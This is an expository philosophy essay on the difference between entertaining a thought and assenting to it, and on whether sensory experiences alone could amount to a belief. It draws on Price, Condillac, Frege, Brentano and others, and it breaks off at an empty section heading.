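# Can a sequence of sensory experiences be a belief? Entertaining, assenting and the attribution of belief to machines

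## What is the difference between having a thought in mind and believing it?

In philosophy, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The word doesn't imply faith or careful thought. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, 2006). But people can also have a thought in mind without believing it, as when they read a novel or follow an argument whose premises they reject. Philosophers call this *entertaining* the thought. Many have called the further step of taking it to be true *assenting* to it.

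Philosophers have long asked what must be added to having a thought in mind for it to become a belief. A harder version of the question is whether a sequence of sensory experiences could be a belief with nothing added. A related question is whether computers can have beliefs. Earlier writers on belief mostly treated thermostats and chess programs as believers in a derivative sense at best. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, think large language models challenge that assumption, because a system with sufficiently complex representations might count as a believer on a wider range of theories than philosophers used to suppose.

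### The mouse in the bathroom

The British philosopher H. H. Price discussed this question at length in his Gifford Lectures, published in 1969. His example in *Lecture 8* is the sentence "There is a mouse in the bathroom". Anyone who knows English understands what sort of situation the sentence describes. Mice do sometimes get into bathrooms, so it may well be true, but it may equally be false, and someone who merely comes across the sentence has no reason to accept or reject it. That person entertains the thought without believing or disbelieving it.

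A *proposition* is something that can be true or false and that different people can believe, deny or merely think of. It is distinct from any sentence, since "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a proposition is. Gottlob Frege held that propositions exist outside space and time, while Bertrand Russell had decided by 1918 that "obviously propositions are nothing", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* recounts. The distinction between entertaining and believing holds on either view.

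An *attitude* is the stance a mind takes to a proposition. Two people may both have in mind the thought that there is a mouse in the house, one hoping it is true because she has lost her pet mouse and the other fearing it. The *content* of a mental state is what the state represents as being so. The content of a belief is true or false, but philosophers more often describe a visual experience as accurate or inaccurate. If there seems to be a mouse by the bath but it is a grey sock, the experience is inaccurate.

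*Qualia* (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn hurts. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, warns that the word also has narrower uses. Some writers reserve it for qualities that are nonphysical and impossible to put into words, and a philosopher who denies that there are qualia may be denying only those. Qualia in the broad sense are hard to deny. *Sensory* qualia belong to the senses and to sensory imagery. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond these. Galen Strawson holds that understanding a sentence involves an experience that no sensation or image accounts for. Tye thinks that no feel would remain without the inner voice, the images and the emotional reactions.

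The last distinction is between occurrent and standing belief. Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but he seldom has the thought. When he does, he believes it *occurrently*, meaning that he is consciously taking it to be true. The rest of the time, while he thinks of other things or sleeps, his belief is a *standing* one. In *Lecture 1* of the Gifford Lectures, Price similarly says that he believed the earth was roughly spherical but only rarely found himself actually assenting to it.

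Gilbert Ryle had mocked the idea of occurrent belief by pointing out how odd it is to say that at half past three one was engaged in believing that Oxford would win the Boat Race. Price replied that it does make sense to say that one *assented* to something at half past three, and he took that word for the event from John Locke and John Henry Newman. He called the theory that treats this event as basic the traditional one. On that theory, to say that a sleeping man believes Oxford will win is to say that he would assent if he considered the matter. The rival, dispositional theory starts from what a believer tends to say, do and feel, and does not identify believing with any single event.

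A stream of sensory experience is a series of events that stops when the person falls into dreamless sleep, so if it can be a belief at all, it can only be an occurrent one.

### What entertaining involves

Price thought that entertaining a proposition might be too basic to analyse fully, but he offered a partial analysis. His first proposal is that to entertain a proposition is to know what it would be like for a sentence to be true. Someone without that knowledge hears only words. A person can have it without being able to find out whether the sentence is true. Most people have no way to find out whether it rained on Neptune three hours ago, but they can still entertain the proposition that it did. A picture, diagram, gesture or mental image can take the place of the sentence, provided the person knows what sort of situation it would correctly depict.

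The trouble with this proposal is that it equates permanent knowledge with a passing event. Someone who has learned the words "mouse", "bathroom" and "in" knows all day long what it would be like for the sentence to be true, but entertains the proposition only at particular moments.

So Price looked for a word that names an event, and the obvious candidates ask for too much. To *consider* what it would be like for there to be a mouse in the bathroom is to dwell on it: how did it get in, and what is the best way of getting it out? To *realize* it fully would mean running through the alternatives that the sentence leaves open, such as whether the mouse is in the bath or under the basin, and whether it is awake. Ordinary understanding is far quicker than that. A fast talker gets through perhaps twenty sentences a minute and listeners keep up. (Price had a teacher at Oxford who did insist on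 thinking out the consequences of every sentence in a philosophical book. He hardly ever got beyond page two.)

Price concluded that to entertain a proposition is to be aware, possibly very briefly, of what it would be like for a sentence or other symbol to be true. This awareness comes with two kinds of readiness. One is to trace what would follow if the sentence were true. The other is to recognise the situation if one came across it, and a person has this readiness even while disbelieving the proposition and so not expecting to come across it. Price insisted that both are more than abilities. He compared them to being poised to run, which is more than being able to run but less than running, and he held that people feel them as part of what having the thought is like.

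That claim bears on the dispute between Strawson and Tye. If Tye is right, whatever people feel when they understand a sentence comes from imagery, inner speech and emotion, and the readiness may be real without having any feel of its own. Price would then have to give up part of his account of what entertaining a thought feels like, though he could keep the readiness itself. He also thought that entertaining involved something more than the two kinds of readiness, which he could point to but not explain.

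Price was firmer in denying that entertaining is a kind of inner looking. Alexius Meinong and others had described it as inspecting a special object, either a timeless proposition or an unrealised possibility. On their view, anyone who thinks falsely of fifteen cats living in the kitchen of New College is gazing at the possibility of fifteen cats. Price thought visual metaphors had misled them. Even when someone thinks in visual images, it is not enough to have the images or scrutinise them. The person must also understand them, as one has to understand a map.

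### The common factor

According to Price, we entertain a proposition whenever we take any attitude towards it. Someone may first doubt that there is a mouse in the bathroom, then suppose it for the sake of argument and finally assent to it, with the same thought in mind throughout. Two people who disagree about whether the mouse is there must also have the same proposition in mind, or they would not be disagreeing. Hoping that there will be kippers for breakfast and fearing that there will be also require having the same thought in mind.

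Entertaining therefore comes before assent, but Price called the priority "logical, not temporal". A person may assent the instant a thought arrives. Anyone who assents to a proposition is also entertaining it, but someone can entertain a proposition without assenting to it. Evidence that people immediately accept most of what they hear would not contradict this claim. Price regarded it as a separate and rather curious question whether anyone ever entertains a proposition with no further attitude at all, such as doubt, hope or supposition. He was inclined to think that this happens, though not often.

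His arguments show that belief, doubt and hope can share a content. It is less clear that these attitudes also share a mental *act*, a single episode of entertaining to which each adds something. Two people can disagree about the mouse as long as their states concern the same proposition, even if those states have a different inner make-up.

In *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel (2013) argues that people could not know what they were judging or doubting unless they had the proposition before their minds, and that having it there is entertaining it. He therefore leans toward treating a judgment (his word for an occurrent belief) as entertaining plus affirming. He does not claim to have proved this, and he grants that some people who look inward will find no such element common to judging and doubting.

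### Neutral on truth and on goodness

Kriegel mainly argues against the theory that every attitude is some mixture of belief and desire. On that theory, being glad that the weather is nice is believing that it is nice and wanting it to be. Fearing a storm is believing that one may come and wanting it not to.

Entertaining a thought differs from both belief and desire. A belief takes a position on whether something is true or false, and a desire on whether it is good or bad. Philosophers also distinguish the two by *direction of fit*. A belief ought to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, while a desire that the world doesn't match is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Kriegel's example of entertaining uses Spinoza's claim that ideas are ordered and connected in the same way as things. A reader can have that thought in mind without wanting it to be true or false, and may be considering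 it precisely because they have no opinion on it. This state has no direction of fit. Beliefs and desires each have one, so Kriegel concludes that no combination of them could produce entertaining, and he counts it as a third basic attitude.

A person can entertain a proposition without wanting to know whether it is true. A man may imagine a conversation with his dead grandfather because he finds it comforting, with no interest in whether it took place. A defender of the recipe might answer that entertaining a proposition is wanting to know whether it is true, but that would cover only cases like the reader of Spinoza who is trying to make up her mind. Kriegel calls her kind of entertaining *considering* and the man's kind *contemplating*, and thinks both are equally neutral.

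This neutrality differs from suspending judgment. People suspend judgment only once the question of truth has come up, and in *Committing to Indecision*, Wagner (2024) describes suspension as a commitment to staying undecided. Doubt also differs from entertaining a thought, because a doubter has at least begun to take a view.

Eric Mandelbaum has argued that the neutral state doesn't exist, and that people believe every proposition as soon as they think of it. Kriegel replies that introspection plainly reveals cases of merely entertaining a proposition. This is some evidence that such episodes occur, but much weaker evidence that no belief forms unnoticed alongside them.

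Kriegel and Price also disagree about whether entertaining a proposition always involves a readiness to reason from it. Kriegel says that someone can contemplate the proposition that he can fly to Persia without being disposed to act or even to reason in any particular way. For Price, entertaining a proposition always includes a readiness to follow out its consequences. If Price is right, being ready to reason from a thought cannot by itself be the mark of believing it, because people who merely entertain the thought are also ready to do some of that reasoning. They are ready to work out what would follow if the thought were true, whereas a believer takes those consequences to hold.

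### Two gaps

Suppose someone experiences a white glare, coldness underfoot, a faint scratching sound and then a small grey patch that moves, and nothing else is going on in their mind. For this sequence of sensory qualia to be the belief that there is a mouse in the bathroom, it would have to amount to the thought that there is a mouse there, and the person would have to assent to that thought.

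The *content gap* is the gap between having sensations and representing something that could be true or false. A moving grey patch, taken simply as a felt quality, is neither true nor false. Similarly, on Price's view, a person can have a whole series of images and still be entertaining nothing. But many philosophers of perception would deny that ordinary experience starts out without content. On the representational theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) sets out, the green of an after-image is a colour that the experience represents something in the room as having. Since nothing green is there, the experience is inaccurate. Russell, by contrast, gave no sign of thinking that the colour patches and sounds in his theory represented anything. Even people who accept the representational theory for vision are unsure whether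 itches and pains represent anything.

The *commitment gap* is the difference between representing something and believing it. *Commitment* is a neutral word for whatever believing adds, which philosophers have variously taken to be an act, a feeling, the mind's default response to any content, or a *functional role*, meaning what typically causes a state and what the state causes. The gap appears whenever two attitudes have the same content. A novelist who vividly imagines a mouse in the bathroom represents the same thing as someone who believes there is one, but does not go to look for a trap. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations also recognize this gap. They require both that a person have a representation of the mouse in the head and that the person be disposed to use it as people use their beliefs, in drawing conclusions and making plans.

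A sequence of qualia that represented something, without any commitment to that being true, would be something like a picture whose owner has no view on whether it is accurate. Commitment also requires content, because a commitment to nothing in particular could not be true or false.

Peter Hanks rejects the division itself. In the Collège de France's *varieties of cancellation*, he argues that nothing can be true or false unless it involves a commitment to how things are, so the idea of a neutral content is incoherent. On his view, to think of the mouse as being in the bathroom is already to do something assertive, and special contexts, such as the "if" clause of a conditional, cancel the assertion. If Hanks is right, philosophers have to explain what keeps a thought from being a belief, rather than what turns a neutral thought into one, as on Price's view. If a stream of experience could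 represent a mouse, it would be a judgment that the mouse was there unless some special context prevented it.

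## Can sensations alone say anything that could be true or false?

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, in *Traité des sensations* (*Treatise on Sensations*, 1754), argued that a mind needs only sensations to make judgments. If he was right, a sequence of sensory qualia could cross the content gap unaided. He imagined a statue built inside like a human being, with a mind that has no ideas yet. Its marble surface blocks every sense, and Condillac opens them one at a time, starting with smell because it seems to contribute least to human knowledge.

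Someone holds a rose to the statue. An onlooker would say that the statue smells a rose, but the statue has no idea of a rose, a nose or anything else outside itself. As far as it can tell, it *is* the smell. It has no notion of change or time either. Even in violent pain, it would not wish for the pain to stop, since it doesn't know that it could be in any other state.

The statue next smells a carnation. The smell of the rose persists after the rose is gone, which Condillac calls memory, so the statue now attends to both smells. He says that attending to two things at once is comparing them, that nobody can compare two smells without noticing that they are alike or different, and that noticing this is judging. So the statue judges that the carnation smell is not the rose smell, and when the rose comes back, it judges that this smell is the same as the earlier one. Since the statue has received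 only smells, Condillac concludes that comparing and judging are transformed sensation.

The philosopher Pierre Laromiguière, who saw himself as completing Condillac's system, objected to Condillac's step from having two smells to comparing them. He argued that a sensation can be an intense pleasure or a sharp pain, but noticing how two sensations are related is never either. He also held that attending is something the mind does, and that it is more than sensing, just as looking is more than seeing.

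The statue may start with more than a capacity for sensation. Condillac believed in an immaterial soul, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, he may have meant only that sensation teaches the soul to use abilities it already has. On that weaker reading, the statue learns to judge by smelling things, but its judgments do not consist of smells.

### Rousseau's two sticks

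In Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), a country priest from Savoy takes the opposite view. "Judging and sensing are not the same thing," he says. He can see a long stick and a short stick at once without judging that one is shorter, just as he can see his whole hand without counting the fingers. To compare the sticks, he has to lay one over the other in thought and judge the result. A being that could only sense would see each stick, or the scene the two make up, but could not compare them.

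Condillac agreed with part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his *Logic* describes guests who arrive at night at a château above a wide plain. At dawn someone opens the shutters for an instant. The guests have the complete visual sensation of fields, towns and mountains, but none of them can say what they saw. Leaving the shutters open gives them no new sensation, only time to attend to one part after another. Condillac's own example therefore suggests that attention is more than sensation. He could reply that each part of the view grows more vivid in turn, but greater vividness would not make a sensation of green anything more than a sensation.

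Rousseau also argues from error. The priest looks at two sticks that are not parallel and says that the short one is a third as long as the other, when it is really a quarter. Rousseau concludes that the mistake must come from the priest's judgment, since it is never false that he senses what he senses. But although nobody makes a mistake just by having a sensation, the sensation might still be inaccurate, as a photograph can distort a face. Rousseau himself calls the sensation an image and asks why it fails to match its model. If it can fail to match, error does not begin with judgment.

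His remark about the separate senses is more useful here. He thought that if people were purely passive, they could never know that the body they touch is the object they see. Someone who hears a faint scratching and sees a small grey patch move has two sensations, and neither includes the information that one animal caused both.

### What an image leaves open

Like smells and patches, even a detailed image may have no content of its own. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a picture of an old man leaning on a stick on a steep path. Most people would say that he is walking up, but the picture would look the same if he were sliding down in that position, and Wittgenstein suggested that a Martian might describe it that way. Adding an arrow would not settle which way he is moving, because people have to understand arrows too.

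In the Gifford Lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (I)*, Price requires a thinker to understand images, not merely have them. This requirement applies to more than ambiguous pictures, because an image is usually more definite than a sentence. The same image of a mouse asleep under the basin could be used to think that there is a mouse in the bathroom, that it is asleep, or that it is under the basin. Denials are even harder to express with images, since an image of a bathroom with no mouse in it is also an image of a bathroom with no cat in it.

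In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam extended the point to everything in a stream of consciousness. He imagined a planet where nobody has ever seen or heard of a tree. A picture of one falls from a passing spaceship, and the inhabitants puzzle over it. They may have mental images exactly like those of someone on Earth picturing a tree, but Putnam denied that their images represent trees. The case is clearer if the "picture" is spilled paint that happened to dry in that shape.

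Putnam argued that these people could have a feeling of understanding and still not understand. Under hypnosis, a man who knows no Japanese might have Japanese sentences about trees running through his mind, along with suitable images and a feeling that he understands them. After the trance, he would find he couldn't explain or use a word of them. Putnam concluded that understanding is an ability to use words and images in the right circumstances, and that no series of images and feelings is an ability.

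These cases support different conclusions. The treeless planet suggests that what an image represents depends partly on where it came from, so images with the right history might still represent things. The trance is meant to show that a series of inner episodes can occur without any understanding. This works only if the hypnotised man's experience could match a Japanese speaker's, which many philosophers would now dispute.

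### Does the order of the sensations help?

Like a picture, a film does not by itself establish that the old man is climbing. A viewer who sees him higher up the path in the next frame can conclude that he is climbing only by assuming that later frames show later events. That assumption could be wrong, since the projectionist may be running the film backwards.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave an example in which the order of experience differs from the order of things. Someone looking over a house sees the roof, then the walls, then the ground, and takes all of them to exist at once. Someone watching a ship drift downstream also has a series of perceptions, but takes the ship to have moved from one place to the next. Kant's explanation was that the viewer could have started at the bottom of the house, whereas nobody could have seen that ship downstream first and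 upstream afterwards. None of the perceptions in either series contains information about which other orders were possible.

It is also unclear how a series of sensations could represent any order. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. He also imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking the sentence. A mind in which each sensation vanished completely before the next arrived would likewise never have the whole series in mind. Condillac recognised this. Without memory, he says, the statue would feel each smell as if for the first time, and whole years would be lost in each present moment.

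Condillac's solution was to let the earlier smell linger. But Eduard Johnson, who translated the *Treatise* into German in 1870, asked how the statue could get the idea of the past from two sensations that are both present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection. A faint smell of rose is still something the statue smells now, and a smell can be faint without seeming to be past. Condillac also couldn't use faintness to mark the past, because he allowed that a memory may be livelier than a present sensation. He describes memory as feeling what one *was*, which already includes the idea of the past that he had to explain.

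To represent a succession, then, a mind must have the earlier and later items together, with one of them *as* earlier. James thought that experience does this for short stretches. On his view the present has some length, so when a second note begins, the listener still experiences the first as just past. Other philosophers, such as Barry Dainton, say that no single moment has to contain both notes, because one experience can last a second or so, with its earlier and later parts experienced together. On both accounts the listener has something besides two notes in a certain order, though it may well belong to experience and not to a further act of thought. The argument therefore rules out representing succession by a bare series of sensations, but not by a stream of experience whose parts are experienced together.

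### Experience with a content of its own

There is good reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that sensations are raw material a mind has to interpret. If every representation needed an interpretation, and each interpretation were a further representation, then the interpretations would need interpreting too, and nothing would ever represent anything. A person sees by having a visual experience, without having to look at the experience the way a viewer has to look at a drawing.

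Representationalism is strongest here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Ludwig, who is looking at a ripe tomato, and George Edward, who is hallucinating one just like it. The red that Ludwig experiences is the redness of the tomato. George Edward's experience also represents a red tomato, and it would be inaccurate even if he never thought about it or compared it with anything. On this view, Rousseau and Price were wrong to look for content only in what a mind does with its sensations, because a sensation already represents the world as being a certain way.

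But representationalists don't think that the felt quality produces this content by itself. A person can represent red by saying the word or sending it in Morse code, without experiencing red. So representationalists have to explain what is special about visual representation, and what makes a brain state represent red at all. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye both answer the second question by saying, roughly, that the state has the function of indicating red things. Dretske and William Lycan accept the consequence that two molecularly identical people could have different sensory qualities if their surroundings differed. They agree with Putnam that nothing purely inner settles what a state represents, and they think the same is true of how it feels.

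Charles Travis (2004) denies that experience represents anything. He argues that something that looks just like a lemon also looks just like a wax lemon, and its look doesn't determine which of the two it must be for the experience to be accurate. This is the problem of Wittgenstein's old man, applied to seeing. A representationalist can reply that the experience represents only simpler properties, such as something yellow, of a certain shape, in a certain place. This is plausible, but it means the experience represents less. An experience that represents a small grey thing moving beside the bath can be inaccurate without representing that there is a mouse.

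Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* explain intentionality, the way mental states are about things, by how experience feels, rather than the other way round. Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) argued for this view by imagining a creature whose experience exactly matches an ordinary person's, although it has no body and lives in very different surroundings. It would still seem to the creature that there were tables and trees around it. It would be wrong about nearly all of this, and it can't be wrong unless its experience represents something. Putnam had earlier used a similar case, a brain kept alive in a vat, to argue that such a creature could not even think about trees. Both arguments may be partly right. The creature may represent objects of certain shapes at certain distances and still have no thoughts about actual trees, with which it has never had contact.

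The theory also offers an answer to Wittgenstein. The picture of the old man is neutral between climbing and sliding, but the experience isn't, because seeing him as climbing feels different from seeing him as sliding. On the same theory, the hypnotised man only believes that he has the experience of a Japanese speaker. These are good replies, but they raise a difficulty for building a belief out of *sensory* qualia. If Strawson is right that understanding has a feel of its own, a purely sensory stream lacks what gives a thought its content. If Tye is right that it doesn't, the content has to come from things like images and inner speech, and Putnam's arguments are strongest against those. Perception is the easier case, since how a scene looks does seem to include where things are.

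### A quality as part of a thought

David Chalmers (2003) gives the clearest example of a quale that helps to fix the content of a concept, in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. He starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. Then she sees a red tomato. She attends to the new quality in her experience and forms a concept of it, which Chalmers calls R. She can now believe that tomatoes cause R experiences. Chalmers calls R a *direct phenomenal concept* because the quality she is experiencing helps to give the concept its content.

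Chalmers argues that the content of a belief about colour experience varies with the experience itself. Inverted Mary is physically identical to Mary and has identical surroundings, but she experiences green where Mary experiences red. When they learn what tomatoes look like, they therefore learn different things. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, two people understand the word "water" in the same way, but their words refer to different things because different liquids fill their lakes. The two Marys differ in the understanding itself, since Mary's belief excludes the possibility that tomatoes cause green experiences and Inverted Mary's does not. The argument assumes that a physical duplicate with inverted colour experiences is at least coherently conceivable, and Chalmers tells readers who reject this assumption that they might want to stop reading.

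Chalmers can also answer an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose that everyone who means addition by "plus" has a special headache. They could not work out from the headache that 68 plus 57 is 125 and not 5. Chalmers replies that the argument has much less force when the concept is of the quality of an experience itself. How a headache feels has a bearing on which other experiences feel the same, even though it has none on arithmetic.

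Even on Chalmers's account, sensations alone do not determine the content of a belief. He says that many experiences pass without the person forming any belief or concept, and that a direct phenomenal concept requires attention and what he calls a cognitive element. Two people with identical visual experiences can form different concepts, because one attends to a red area on the right and the other to a green area on the left, or because one picks out an exact shade and the other a broader range of reds. The attempt can also fail, as when Nancy tries to pick out the precise shade of a patch without noticing that its two halves differ slightly, and so picks out no quality at all. On this point Chalmers is closer to Laromiguière than to Condillac. The beliefs he describes are also about experience, and a belief about a mouse would require further concepts.

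### Content without belief

Even if all these replies succeed, an experience can represent something that the person having it doesn't believe. George Edward may know that he is hallucinating a red tomato. His experience still represents one, but he doesn't believe that it is there. (Some philosophers think that perceiving includes a kind of belief that survives such knowledge, but they need an argument about commitment to show it.) Similarly, if the feel of someone's imagery makes it represent a mouse in the bathroom, it does so for a novelist imagining the mouse as much as for someone who believes it is there. A defender of phenomenal intentionality might answer that the believer's stream of experience feels different from the novelist's. But this makes commitment itself a feeling, which the case for qualia as the source of content doesn't establish.

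Mary can use her concept R in a desire to have more R experiences as easily as in a belief, so the concept doesn't determine which attitude she has. The hard case is her thought that *this* experience is R, when the experience she is picking out is the one that gave R its content. Chalmers calls this a direct phenomenal belief and points out that it can't be false. It is also difficult to imagine Mary understanding the thought and withholding her assent. But Chalmers starts with a belief and shows that it must be true, which doesn't show that the quality and the concept together are enough to make her believe anything.

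## What does assent add to a thought that is merely entertained?

The Stoic school, which Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, gave an early and detailed account of assent as a separate step. A person first has an *impression*, for example that there is a mouse in the bathroom. In adult humans, an impression already has content that can be true or false. The person then assents to it, rejects it or suspends judgment, and has a belief only if they assent. If the impression is that it would be right to set a trap, assent leads to an *impulse*, and the person acts.

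Cicero describes how Zeno used his hands to illustrate the steps from impression to knowledge. He held up an open palm for an impression and curled his fingers slightly for assent. He made a fist for grasping a truth, then wrapped his other hand around it for knowledge, which he thought only a wise man has.

The Stoics accepted that even a wise man can't prevent the first stage. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of crossing the sea in a storm with a Stoic philosopher, who turned pale. When Gellius asked him about it afterwards, the philosopher took out a book in which Epictetus writes that anyone may turn pale at a sudden crash before having time to think, but a wise man doesn't assent to the impression that something terrible is happening. The story fits the theory, but it also fits the possibility that the philosopher believed for a few seconds that something terrible was happening and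 then changed his mind.

Another Stoic, Sphaerus, was fooled by something very like Travis's wax lemon. King Ptolemy served him wax pomegranates and, when Sphaerus took them for real ones, announced that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to its being *reasonable* that they were pomegranates. This may have been a quick excuse, but he had a point, because someone who trusts how a thing looks can still have more than one proposition to assent to.

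### Descartes on the intellect and the will

In the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes assigned entertaining and assenting to different faculties. People perceive ideas through the intellect, and nobody makes a mistake just by having them. Through the will, people affirm ideas, deny them, or do neither. They go wrong because they can affirm far more than they clearly understand. In *Belief and the Will*, O'Hear (2009) acknowledges the appeal of this kind of explanation, since people's beliefs do not always follow their evidence.

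Price discusses this theory in the Gifford Lecture *The Freedom of Assent in Descartes and Hume*. He says Descartes cared most about the freedom to *withhold* assent. Without it, nobody could follow the Method of Doubt, which requires people to suspend judgment about things they have believed all their lives. This freedom also let Descartes clear God of blame for human error, because anyone who assents to a falsehood could have refrained.

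Descartes allowed one exception. People can't withhold assent from what they clearly and distinctly perceive to be true, such as that they are now thinking. Mary's thought that *this* experience is R seems to be of the same kind. On Descartes's view she nevertheless does two things, because a clear understanding only produces an irresistible inclination of the will. But if one never occurs without the other, nothing about Mary's case itself shows that there are two. Descartes has to rely on other cases, in which people understand a thought perfectly well and don't affirm it. (Spinoza replied that there is no separate will, and that having an idea already involves affirming it.)

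### Brentano on acknowledging and rejecting

Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* appeared in 1874, agreed that judging is more than merely having something in mind, which he called *presentation*. *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000) sets out his argument, which eliminates other explanations of the difference. A judgment is not just a combination of ideas, because someone who wonders whether any tree is red has already combined red and tree. The difference is not in content, since people can affirm, deny or ask about the same thing. Nor is a judgment a more intense presentation, because confidence and the intensity of a sensation do not belong on one scale.

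That left Alexander Bain's suggestion that beliefs are the ideas that dispose people to act. John Stuart Mill objected that if one idea moves people to act and another doesn't, the ideas themselves must differ. Brentano agreed, and concluded that judging is a basic way of relating to an object and can't be analysed into anything simpler. The weakest step in this argument is Mill's inference from a difference in effects to a difference in the ideas. Two similar ideas might have different effects because of what else is in the mind, just as one of two identical keys can stop working because someone has changed the lock.

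Brentano also claimed, more surprisingly, that judgments are not attitudes to propositions. On his view, to believe that there is a mouse in the bathroom is to *acknowledge* a mouse in the bathroom, and to disbelieve it is to *reject* one. Even "All mice are grey" expresses the rejection of a mouse that isn't grey. Mill wrote to him that he couldn't follow this. He said that believing in an elephant can only mean believing that an elephant exists, which takes two terms. In *Belief-that and Belief-in*, Kriegel (2018) thinks that Brentano's analysis is much more defensible than it sounds, though he finds two real drawbacks in it.

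Brentano's best evidence came from perception. A dog that chases a canary takes the canary to be real, probably without applying the concept of existence. If seeing the bird is a way of acknowledging it, then a sensory experience could be a judgment without containing a proposition, and the content gap would matter much less. But someone who sees a canary can refuse to accept that it is there, because they have been wrongly told that it is a hallucination. Brentano later answered that this person acknowledges and rejects the bird at the same time. That description is possible, but only someone who already thinks that seeing is judging has a reason to prefer it.

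### Frege's separation of grasping from judging

Frege accepted that there are propositions, which he called "thoughts", and distinguished *grasping* a thought from *judging* it to be true. *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952) collects several of his writings on this distinction. In the logical notation he published in 1879, a small vertical stroke in front of a formula shows that the writer judges it to be true. The formula for "unlike magnetic poles attract one another" expresses a judgment only when it has this stroke. Otherwise it just gives readers the idea of such an attraction, so that they can, for instance, draw conclusions from it and test them.

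Frege's essay "Negation" (1919) argues from the nature of questions that understanding a thought is separate from judging it to be true. Investigators once asked whether people could catch tuberculosis from cattle. They had to understand the question before they could look for the answer. If understanding it had already involved judging that people could catch the disease, they would have answered the question by asking it. And if the true answer had been no, they would still all have been discussing the same thing. Frege adds that trial by jury would be silly if each juror understood the question in a private sense.

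Frege needed only one kind of judgment, where Brentano had two. In Frege's view, to deny that there is a mouse in the bathroom is to judge it true that there isn't one. Peter Geach (1965) defends Frege's position in *Assertion* by pointing out that people reason in the same way whether or not a premise contains "not". The argument "If there is no mouse, the cat will sleep; there is no mouse; so the cat will sleep" has the ordinary pattern "if p then q; p; so q". If denying were a separate act, logicians would have to recognise two patterns here and would gain nothing by it.

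### The same thought with and without assent

People who disagree have the same content in mind, so that content can't determine which of two jurors believes that the accused is guilty. A critic could still say that the jurors' other thoughts differ, and that this difference explains their disagreement without any act of assent.

On his way to give a lecture, Price wonders whether his watch is slow. He looks at the clock in the corridor and now believes that his watch is slow. His thought about the watch is the same before and after, but he has also seen the clock, so the change may consist entirely of new content elsewhere in his mind. Against this, Price observes in the Gifford Lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)* that a person may be completely convinced of something today and much less sure of it tomorrow, although the evidence hasn't changed. This is good reason to think that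 belief depends on more than a person's evidence. It doesn't show that the extra factor is an *act*, since people don't usually notice themselves doing anything as a conviction fades overnight.

The third argument comes from conditionals. A juror may accept that if the accused was in Rome at the time, he did not commit the murder, without knowing where he was or whether he did it. According to Frege, the juror then makes one judgment but has three thoughts in mind: the whole conditional and its two parts. Suppose a hotel register now convinces her that the accused was in Rome. She can conclude that he did not commit the murder, but only if "he was in Rome" means the same now that she asserts it as it did in the conditional, where she didn't.

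Geach calls this the *Frege point*. It counts against Brentano's treatment of existence, because people can say "either there is a Loch Ness monster or many observers have been unreliable" without acknowledging any monster. The words "there is" must therefore contribute to the content of the sentence, whether or not anyone asserts it. Gilbert Ryle had objected that a statement can't occur unstated, so the "if" clause can't contain the statement that the speaker later makes. Geach answered that the problem is only with the word "statement". Someone who says "if p then q" puts p forward for consideration and can then assert it.

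The conditional shows that the same thought can occur with and without belief, but not whether the mind has to add something to get the belief or take something away to prevent it. Geach himself considers the idea that a thought is automatically a belief unless it occurs as part of a more complicated thought, and he says that this is compatible with the Frege point. Hanks's theory of cancellation, on which the word "if" removes an assertion that is otherwise there, is a more radical idea of the same sort.

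### Why assent cannot be more content

Assenting to a thought can't simply be having the further thought that it is true, though that is the obvious way to describe what a believer adds. Suppose a person assents to the thought that there is a mouse in the bathroom by thinking that it is true that there is a mouse in the bathroom. This second thought can also be merely entertained, as when an actor says it on stage or when it follows an "if". So she must assent to it as well, which on this theory requires a third thought, that it is true that it is true that there is a mouse in the bathroom. She can merely entertain that one too, and repeating the step gives her a longer thought each time without ever giving her a belief.

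The same problem arises for any other words that might seem to express conviction, such as "I am sure of it" or "the evidence is overwhelming". Frege himself made a version of this mistake in 1879, when he explained his judgment stroke as a predicate meaning "is a fact". As Geach notes, that predicate can itself occur unasserted. Frege later gave this explanation up, and in "On Sense and Reference" he says that "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" contains only the same thought as "5 is a prime number".

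David Hume had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The imagination can join any idea to any other, so if believing something meant adding another idea to it, people could believe whatever they liked. Because they can't, Hume inferred that belief lies in how an idea feels.

The regress argument doesn't refute his answer, because a feeling isn't a further proposition that someone might entertain without believing it. Nor does it refute an account of belief in terms of its causes and effects. It rules out only the view that commitment is something further that the thinker represents. That is still a serious restriction for a stream of experience, because a sharper image of the mouse, or an inner voice that says "there really is one", only adds to what the stream represents. An actor rehearsing the part of a frightened guest could have the same image and hear the same inner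 voice without believing there is a mouse.

### Preference and confidence

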